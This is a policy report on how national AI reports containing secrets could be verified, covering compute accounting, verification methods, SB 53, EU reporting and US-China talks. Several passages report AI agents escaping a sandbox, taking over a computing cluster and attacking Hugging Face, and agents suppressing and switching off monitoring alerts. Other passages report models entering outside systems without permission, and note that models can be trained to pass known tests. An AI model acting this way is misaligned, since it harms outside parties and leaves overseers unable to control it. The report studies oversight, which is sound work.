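# Expert review of national AI reports that contain commercial and security secrets

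## What a national AI report would contain and why parts of it are secret

In a national AI report, a state would tell other states how it is keeping its pledges on artificial intelligence (AI), based partly on information from its companies. No such reporting system exists yet. The idea comes from climate policy, where countries that joined the Paris Agreement of 2015 choose their own targets, report on them and submit the reports to outside experts. A state might similarly pledge that its developers will test every powerful AI model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or that they will protect it from theft, and then report on this every year or two. Much of the evidence needed to make these reports believable is secret.

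Diplomats call the arrangement pledge-and-review. Each state writes its own commitment, reports on it at fixed intervals and lets other states review the report. This suits rivals who cannot agree on a common limit, because no state has to accept a figure that another picked. Enforcement is weak because no court fines a state for missing its own target. The pressure to comply comes from embarrassment and from the likelihood that other states will loosen their own pledges if they see a neighbour cheating. Neither pressure works if a false report goes undetected, so the arrangement depends heavily on the review.

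### What the report would describe

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers called model weights. Developers start with random values, then repeatedly feed in text, images or exercises, measure how far the output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes a model. A large run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Shorter runs then turn the raw model into an assistant or teach it to write software. These can change its abilities a good deal, so a complete report would list them as well as the first run.

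Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. A common rule of thumb is six operations per token (a word or piece of a word) for each weight in use. For a model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text, that gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it from the number of chips and the time booked, before there is a model to test. It is a rough measure because better methods get the same ability out of less compute.

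The same 200 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, make a file of about 400 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who copies that file has the model without paying for the training.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous tasks. Testers might ask it to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it, or to work out why a laboratory procedure with a virus keeps failing. Current models clearly beat human virologists on such laboratory questions, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington.

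Safeguards are measures that keep people from misusing or stealing a model and keep the model from acting harmfully. (In the nuclear field, the word means inspection of nuclear material.) They include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering what users ask, strictly controlling who can reach the weights, and testing models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. These safeguards sometimes fail. IFP reports that in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox together, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A national report that covered only released products would have left these models out.

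### Who owns the secrets and what a leak would do

Secrets in this field belong to several parties, and the damage from a leak depends heavily on the kind of secret.

| Kind of secret | Examples | Usual owner | Harm from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Training algorithms, choice of data, costs | The company | Competitors catch up more cheaply |
| Model weights | The finished model as a file | The company | The thief has the whole model and can strip out its safeguards |
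| Security secrets | Offensive cyber ability, military use, data-centre defences | The state, and the company for its own sites | Rivals learn what to copy, fear or get around |
| Dangerous test material | Questions, answers and model outputs on pathogens, weapons or software attacks | The company, a testing institute or the state | Any reader gets help in doing harm |

Trade secrets are the most ordinary of these. They lose value quickly as methods improve, the loss is mostly financial, and a court can award damages against someone who breaks a confidentiality agreement. The theft of model weights is harder to remedy, because a court cannot recover a file copied abroad. IFP wants the US defence department, the intelligence agencies and technical bodies to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and to test them in a government facility, which suggests that companies do not yet guard weights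 well enough. A reviewer seldom needs to hold the weights, since testers can query a model while it stays on its owner's machines.

Security secrets can include the threshold used to judge a model. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified US process for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models and deciding which of them count as "covered frontier models". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the benchmark is secret because published thresholds could reveal something about US offensive and defensive cyber operations. An American report could therefore state that a model fell below the threshold without disclosing the threshold.

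Nuclear risk gives a more encouraging example of how secret testing can produce something outsiders may see and use, even when the results stay secret. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of US nuclear warheads, has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment to assess how they might help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society adds that this work led the agency and the company to develop classifiers, programs that pick out dangerous nuclear requests, and that other developers are getting the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

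Test material on pathogens or weapons is dangerous no matter who reads it. A set of hard virology questions with good answers is partly a manual, so a friendly government has as much reason as a hostile one to keep it secret. Another reason for secrecy is that public questions end up in training data, and the next model may then score well from memory.

Split ownership of the secrets complicates any review. A government may have no right to pass on a company's trade secrets, and a company is not allowed to disclose classified findings about its own product, so a review team could need permission from both. A government may also lack the facts. The reports that would matter most, from the United States and China, would for now partly cover things those governments have not measured. The main American body for testing advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), relies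 on voluntary arrangements with the companies. The June order only encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. That same month, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports while the order took effect. According to Asia Society, China has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

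Suppose a state reports that its most capable model cannot plan an attack on a power grid, and a rival doubts it. The state could publish the test scores, but the rival might reply that the tests were easy. The state could then publish the tasks, along with an account of how hard its testers tried to get the best out of the model. Each disclosure makes the claim more believable, but together they give the rival a collection of attack problems, a measure of how far the state's models get with them, and a fair idea of what the state worries about at home. Claims about safeguards have the same problem, because a full description of a data centre's security also shows an attacker where it is weak.

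Arms control scholars call this the transparency-security trade-off. An agreement needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but that openness can also leave an honest side exposed. If a government thinks the exposure is more dangerous than the cheating, it will prefer no agreement, even when both sides would gain from one that worked.

A single figure can reveal a secret when combined with another. Under the rule of thumb for compute, dividing a model's training compute by six times its number of weights gives the approximate quantity of training data, which the developer may regard as a trade secret. A government that releases the training compute therefore has to consider what its rivals already know about the number of weights.

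Secrecy also protects dishonest states and companies. A state that has broken a pledge will say the matter is classified, as would a state with a real military secret, and a reader of their reports cannot tell which is which. Companies are similarly tempted to call an embarrassing test result a trade secret.

But the trade-off is much harsher for some facts than for others. A rival could find a good deal of reassurance in learning whether a developer ran a test before or after release, whether outsiders took part, and whether anyone acted on a bad result, and it would learn almost nothing about building models. By contrast, the source code of a training program would help a competitor a lot and prove little about safety. The designers of a sensible reporting system would ask for facts about testing and the response to it to be made public, and would think hard before asking for source code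 at all. They would still need a way to handle information that falls between the two, such as test scores and security details.

### Three approaches to reporting

In self-reporting, a party publishes its own statements without an outside check of the evidence. The party reveals only what it chooses to, and readers have to take the rest on trust.

In a technical expert review, a team of outside specialists examines a national report. The team may see confidential material and publish its own report without it. Other states then rely on the team's judgement, and the reviewed state trusts the team to keep the material confidential.

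Aggregated disclosure means publishing totals or ranges for several firms, sites or states instead of individual figures. A government might publish the combined training compute of all its developers, which hides each company's share but may also hide a company that broke the rules.

### Where things stand in late 2026

No known treaty obliges a state to report to others on how its companies train, test and guard their most capable models. The closest is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation. It is the first binding international treaty on AI and had 21 signatories on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Union had ratified it a month earlier. According to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it takes effect only after five ratifications, three of them by members of the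 Council. Parties will have to report periodically on how they apply it. However, the treaty deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it lets states leave out activities that protect their national security, which involve many of the secrets that are hardest to report on.

Employees of the leading AI companies have pressed for something more specific. Their July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early copy had 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; IFP later put the number at over 1,300.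 The signatories wanted the option to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, arguing that no company or country will slow down alone while its competitors carry on.

They did not mention national reports either, but a country that slows down will want to know whether the others have done the same. IFP finds the word "pacing" vague and suggests a conditional version, in which governments would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds, and steer money and computing power elsewhere once a company crosses one. Reporting on such a pledge would be unusually hard because it would concern research inside the companies, which they guard more closely than almost anything they sell. IFP also recommends building a data centre whose workings outsiders could fully verify, and using the American dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

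American and Chinese officials first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed after the change of government in Washington. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the channel being staffed by generalist diplomats and security officials from bodies with no technical capacity or authority over advanced models. Talks resumed in September 2026 as part of the trade negotiations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Days later, during Xi's state visit, the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They match closely, except that the American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's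 preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

The plans are modest so far. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Methods are much easier to share than results. In mid-November it was still not public who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

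Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how to check that promise. Bessent also defended tight limits on the chips China may buy and called some Chinese models dangerous (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026), while Trump told the same summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Neither government has publicly committed to reporting on its own companies' models. The two presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at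 the G20 summit in Miami.

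## Writing claims that a reviewer can check

If a government writes in its national AI report that "we develop AI responsibly", reviewers cannot test the claim, because no document could prove it false. They cannot test promises about intentions either. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues accept that such promises can help to build norms, but leave them out of their study because another state can check only what leaves evidence.

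Vague claims are also harmful in themselves. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage lists vague, unverifiable claims alongside mistaken and fraudulent ones, and warns that competitors who are suspicious of each other could cut corners as a result. Governments that distrust each other's reports would face the same temptation.

### From a pledge to a claim

A checkable claim has a subject, a quantity, a date, a method of measurement and named evidence. "Our developers test powerful models for dangerous abilities before release" is more specific than "responsibly", but a company that ran one easy test on one model could claim to meet it. A better version might read: "Between 2 and 20 March, Company X ran the agreed 1,000-task test on version 3 of its model, which it released on 4 May. The model solved 120 tasks, with up to ten attempts at each. Company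 X holds the logs of every attempt." A reviewer can ask for those logs, count the solved tasks and repeat part of the test.

Two honest testers could report very different scores for the same model if they allow it different numbers of attempts. A model that solves a task once in every twenty attempts, on average, has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

A figure from Anthropic caused similar confusion in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. After the first stage of training, on text, developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training program strengthens whatever earned a good score. The figure covered both stages, but according to the forum user backslashN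 (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, readers learned this only from a clarification on Twitter. Another reader was still guessing which models were the exceptions. A national report would need to print the counting rule next to the number.

Even an exact claim can miss the purpose of the pledge. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that reviewers could prove that a model took fewer than a given number of operations, but somebody would still have to work out whether that made it safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have to connect a measurable limit to a safety goal in their draft treaty, which restricts the scale of training as one way to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. Kaplan discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training.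 OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed basing shared limits partly on it. Pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, so a developer could respect a limit on loss and still make its model far more capable in the second stage.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observed that developers who want to make verifiable claims may lack the means to do so. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company keep a database of every job on its chips, recording the kind of work, who started it, the chip-hours it took, and the model and data involved. The company would calculate its public figures from the database, and an auditor could trace a published total back to individual jobs. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version. They think stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6%.

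### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it contains everything the rules require. A state that describes one training run accurately and omits a second has filed a correct but incomplete declaration.

Baker and colleagues split correctness and completeness into two checks each. For correctness, reviewers have to establish that the chips did what the state claims and that the result complies with the pledge. A report can pass the first check and fail the second, as when a state truthfully declares a model that lacked a required approval and hopes that nobody notices. For completeness, reviewers have to look for unreported work in data centres they know about, and for data centres nobody has told them about. A state that cheats will choose the easiest route, so the system is roughly as strong as its weakest check.

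Nuclear inspectors also look for both kinds of fault. In countries under its full inspection agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA (2022), tries to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country. It promises "credible assurances" rather than absolute ones. The IAEA counts material as undeclared only if the state had a duty to declare it, and this definition is useful for AI too. Under a rule that covers runs above 10²⁶ operations, a country can legally leave out a run of 9 × 10²⁵, and that run would not count as undeclared.

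It is usually easier to show that something happened than that it did not. Good logs can establish that a training run took place, but they can't rule out another run that was recorded elsewhere or not at all. The same is true of a model's abilities. Harack and colleagues explain that a state can prove it has an ability by demonstrating it, but that proving it lacks one takes a great deal of evidence of different kinds.

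Inspectors start from declared sites and people, which give them something definite to check, and separately look for omissions and contradictions. They can also count an input that is in limited supply, which for AI means chips. The more of a country's computing its government can account for, the less is left for a hidden run.

How well this works depends heavily on how much computing the country has. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 1.3 × 10²² a year, so about 8,000 of them could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year. In a country with 10,000 such chips, reviewers who had accounted for 90% of the computing could rule out a hidden run of that size on those chips. In a country with a million, the missing 10% would be enough for a dozen such runs. Even the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope for in company figures would leave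 enough for seven. These calculations also exclude any chips the reviewers don't know about.

Some negative claims are worded as positive ones. To check a company's claim that certain chips did only inference (running a finished model), a reviewer has to rule out any training on those chips. A government that offers a low score on a test of dangerous abilities as reassurance is also making a partly negative claim, because it implies that a better tester would not have got much more out of the model.

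### From the company to the government to the international body

Most of the figures in a national AI report would go from a company to its government, and then from the government to an international body. The first step already exists in some places. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that by mid-2025 the European Union, the United States and China all had laws or initiatives that involved developers reporting on what their systems can do. It warns that such reporting does not replace outside checks.

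A false figure can enter when the company reports to its government or when the government reports to the international body. A company whose training run took 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations might report 2.0 × 10²⁶ to avoid a stricter rule, or because an engineer forgot to count the second stage of training, and the government would pass the number on in good faith. Or the company might report the correct figure and an official might change it to 2.0 × 10²⁶. If that part of the report is confidential, the company may never see what its government sent. The international body receives the same number in every case, and cannot tell from the number alone who got it wrong or whether anyone lied.

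Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to assign blame. A government should normally spot a violation on its own territory sooner than foreign reviewers would, so its failure to report one could count as a sign of complicity. This seems fair for a government with strong powers over its companies, but it is much less fair where the regulator sees only what companies volunteer, as is largely the case in the United States today.

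Tampering at the second step may be easier to catch. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes cryptographic commitments, which are codes that identify a file without revealing its contents. A company could send such a code to the international body on the day it files its figures at home. Reviewers who later saw the filing could check it against the code to confirm that nobody had altered it on the way. This check would not detect a figure that was already false when the company filed it, even if a government had pressured the company to falsify it.

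Researchers have given the second step little attention. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, does not cover how the United States and China would check that the other was enforcing the rules properly at home. It notes that legal and commercial obstacles may cause problems before technical ones do.

### Three kinds of check

American and Chinese researchers have at least begun to work on these questions together. Twelve authors from the United States, China and elsewhere wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) for the Safe AI Forum. The paper examines how the aims of AI governance can become "concrete, checkable claims" and divides the ways of checking them into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

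Most existing proposals fit fairly well under those names. Oversight relies on whistleblowers and on people who are allowed to ask questions, read records and interview staff. Proof relies on evidence from the computation itself. A reviewer might repeat a sample of the training steps and check whether the result matches, or run an approved test program on data that stays hidden. Harack reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic have demonstrated the second method, with each side keeping its data from the other. Infrastructure means equipment in or around the data centre, such as security features in the chips, devices that record the traffic between them, and power meters.

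Shih and colleagues regard the three as complementary and say that they vary in maturity. Oversight is the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes simple and well supported by precedent, but doubt how well they would work where only a few loyal people know the secret. They expect the hardware methods to remain open to evasion until research has advanced substantially. A team that reviewed a national report next year would therefore depend mostly on people and documents. This has one advantage, since an employee may well know about undeclared runs as well as declared ones, while a mathematical proof about a declared run does not help to find an undeclared one.

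### The report of State A

In an invented example, State A files a national AI report with four entries covering one calendar year. The run in entry 1 produced the model in entries 3 and 4.

| Entry | Could be public | Should stay confidential |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One training run of 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations | The rounded total, the month the run ended, the counting rule | Number of weights, amount of data, chip logs, training code |
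| 2. No other run above 10²⁶ operations | The statement itself and the counting rule | List of sites and chips, logs of all other large jobs, any military work |
| 3. A model that solves 12% of an agreed 1,000-task test of dangerous capability | The score, the test dates, the attempts and computing allowed | The tasks, the answers, what the model wrote |
| 4. Safeguards that fail on fewer than 0.1% of the requests in an agreed class of disallowed requests | The failure rate, the model version, a broad description of the class | The exact requests, the ones that got through, the design of the filters |

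State A's company may object to publishing even the total in entry 1. The Noahpinion guest post *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that the leading companies in both the United States and China probably know such industry-level figures already, so publishing them would change little. That argument is persuasive for a rounded total but less so for the details behind it. A rival who learned that the model has a trillion weights could combine that with the total and the rule of six operations per weight per token to estimate that the training data was roughly 33 trillion tokens.

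Entry 2 is the easiest to publish and depends the most on secret evidence. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, although Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They consider records of what the chips did more sensitive, since these contain the models and methods. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is also a weakness. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it, State A could be truthful in entry 2 and still leave out several of its best models.

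The tasks in entry 3 have to stay hidden from State A's own developer as well as from the public because, as Harack warns, a developer who has seen them can train a model to pass them. The states would probably have to agree on how to choose and mark the tasks, then leave the tasks themselves with a testing body. The computing budget should be public, because the 12% figure is hard to interpret without it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that longer tasks take more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first and can make a model look weaker than it is.

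For entry 4, State A has to say who wrote the requests. A filter that stops 99.9% of clumsy questions from ordinary users may do much worse against people who work full-time on getting around it. The number of requests also matters, because a 0.1% failure rate over ten million requests means 10,000 failures. The requests that got through need the closest protection, because anyone who obtained the list could use it against the model until the company fixed the weaknesses.

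## What self-reporting on AI has produced so far

AI companies have been answering an official international questionnaire since 2025, and California and the European Union now legally require some of them to report. Their filings so far give a fair idea of the material governments would have for a national AI report.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The questionnaire grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, began in 2023 during Japan's presidency. That December, the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, then wrote the questionnaire to find out how companies were applying the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that organisations that build, supply or use advanced AI may respond, and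 that the OECD publishes their answers.

The first version had 39 open questions, on subjects from risk testing to labelling AI-generated content. It opened in February 2025, and the OECD had published 19 reports by the start of May. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, counted 24 by late November, though the OECD gives 25 for the first round. Nine of the 24 reporting organisations were Japanese and seven were American. Most were large companies, but three had fewer than ten employees.

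The reports are hard to compare. They range from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to web pages, which a company can rewrite or delete after filing.

The companies' answers are even harder to verify. Many questions asked whether an organisation did X, and companies tended to reply that they had a policy on X. They described red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave an error rate or a test score. Bogen and colleagues also found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Answers like these could not support an entry as exact as State A's test score.

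The least informative reports may have come from the companies with the most to disclose. Some developers of large models referred readers to policy documents they had already published and were vague about how the policies worked in practice, even though these companies face intense public scrutiny and have plenty of staff. They may also be reluctant to have their reports compared. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participants and met objections when they proposed scoring or ranking the reports. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped to develop the questionnaire filed a report.

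The OECD's role is to receive, publish and analyse the reports, not to examine the evidence behind them. Its first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), drew on what 20 organisations had written about themselves. Bogen and colleagues recommended that companies disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor had reviewed, who the auditor was, when the review took place and what it found. This would take little effort, and readers would at least know which parts had not been independently reviewed.

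The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), it has a simpler form, which should suit small firms, and covers newer technology such as AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It also distinguishes between companies that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that only use them. This should make the answers easier to compare, but none of the announced changes lets outsiders check the answers. More than 50 organisations promised to report, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school. The OECD's next analysis will cover reports received by 1 September 2026.

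### What California asks for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of the duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Each of these larger companies must write, publish and follow its own rules for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

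The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out who sees what:

| Document | Timing | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own rules, called a frontier AI framework | Review every year; publish major changes within 30 days | Anyone |
| Transparency report on a new model, with summaries of risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | At or before release | Anyone |
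| Summary of risk assessments for models in use inside the company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The same office |
| The office's own summary of incidents, without names | Every year from January 2027 | Anyone |

A company may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. The same rule could be useful for national AI reports, because readers can see that something is missing and investigators can later request the original.

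Under the law, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. Under the final text, if a model escapes its sandbox and hurts nobody, the escape seems to be reportable only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

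SB 53's compute threshold leaves a second gap. The law has a clear counting rule, which includes reinforcement learning and other later training, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the threshold by the company's own count, so California could not require a transparency report for them. The state's Department of Technology has to recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definitions, and must consider, among other things, how easily outsiders could verify which models are covered.

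### What California can verify

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's SB 53 as a bargain. The companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to check their claims. The law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. The report still concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

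Critics think California's SB 53 barely provides for checking what companies report. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, finds "no systematic way to verify compliance" in the law and expects enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. The text of the law largely supports this. The Office of Emergency Services has to review incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue, but nobody has a duty to compare a company's statements with its records. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but the California Legislature removed that requirement.

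SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that can incur it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. Employees have some protection if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law, but the law's main whistleblower rules cover only those whose job involves managing the risk of safety incidents, so an engineer on a training team may well not be covered.

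California may return to the question of audits. A new bill, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies. It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

### Confidential reports to the European Union

The European Union relies much more on confidential reporting. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ training operations, or once the developer knows that it will. This threshold is a tenth of California's. Companies can also sign the EU's Code of Practice for such models to help show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign must send a model report to the AI Office, a department of the Commission, before putting a model on the European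 market. The report describes the model, the risks the developer examined, the tests and safeguards it used, and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The public gets at most a summary, with the sensitive parts removed.

The Commission can check these reports by demanding documents, testing a model itself or appointing independent experts to test it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers, including for giving false or misleading answers to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

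Of the existing schemes, reporting to the EU's AI Office comes closest to technical expert review, although companies write the reports and only the AI Office reads them. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how good the reports are, and only the AI Office could notice if a company's report differed from what it told the public.

### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses it again, and an independent board committee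 receives reports from all of them.

The accord had no deadlines at first. In early December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. They also aim to hold the first board committee meeting by the end of January. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

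An outside auditor who sees the evidence would be better than a questionnaire. But the company chooses the auditor, and the findings go to the company's board. A government could use them in a national AI report only if the company passed them on, and a foreign reader would still want to know what the auditor had been allowed to see. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it. Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, even though the accord depends on outside auditors.

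### Disclosures in dispute

The clearest dispute under SB 53 is over risk tiers that OpenAI did not publish. In its May 2026 frontier AI framework, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

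OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It had published assessments under a different internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra's cyber abilities "critical", the highest level. It called that policy the foundation of its approach and said the newer framework explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control.

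Anyone could find this gap, because OpenAI had published both the promise and the reports that were supposed to fulfil it. But those documents do not show whether OpenAI assessed the risk and kept the result private, or never assessed it.

A larger dispute followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI announced the incident itself, and a month later it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was already investigating. He served a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*) and sued on 16 November.

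In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring them that it ran risky experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He says that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

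According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No questionnaire had produced that figure. Bonta says the company would not give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on Bonta's allegations. The front page of the complaint cites California's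 laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53, so the case may settle little about what that newer law requires.

According to Duball, The New York Times obtained internal emails suggesting that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before the attack.

### How far self-reporting can go

Self-reporting is cheap and quick. The OECD had 19 reports within three months of opening its questionnaire, without sending anyone to a data centre or negotiating access to secrets. Companies also found it useful because it made them work out who was responsible for what and where their policies had gaps. If every report had needed a team of specialists with security clearance, the first round would probably have been much smaller and slower.

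Self-reporting also brings some embarrassing facts to light. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has reported an incident of its own. These disclosures deserve some credit, since a company with no interest in candour would have kept quiet. But readers still do not know how many other incidents there were, and a handful of published cases gives a different impression when set beside a count of more than 80.

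Public statements can be used against the companies that make them, as both disputes show, but only if the statements are specific. OpenAI exposed itself to the Midas Project's complaint by promising a tier for each of four dangers. A competitor that had promised only to "consider" those dangers would have been safe from such a complaint. SB 53 makes the problem worse by letting each company write the rules it must follow, which rewards vague rules. Governments could avoid this by agreeing on a minimum set of figures that every national report must contain.

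The main weakness remains that the public has not seen the evidence, and the author may not have seen all of it either. In the days between the attack on Hugging Face and Hugging Face's warning, an OpenAI manager could have said in good faith that the company's test models were contained. The statement would have been false, and SB 53's exemption for honest and reasonable mistakes might well have protected it. A ban on lying does little about such errors, so somebody has to look at the logs.

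Governments would have their own motives when writing a national report, as false catch figures in fishing have shown. A minister's signature on a company's statement adds no evidence. Existing self-reports would still save a review team time. The team could start with the public documents, list the promises with no published result and the passages the company blacked out, and ask for those records first.

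## False catch and emissions figures and how they were exposed

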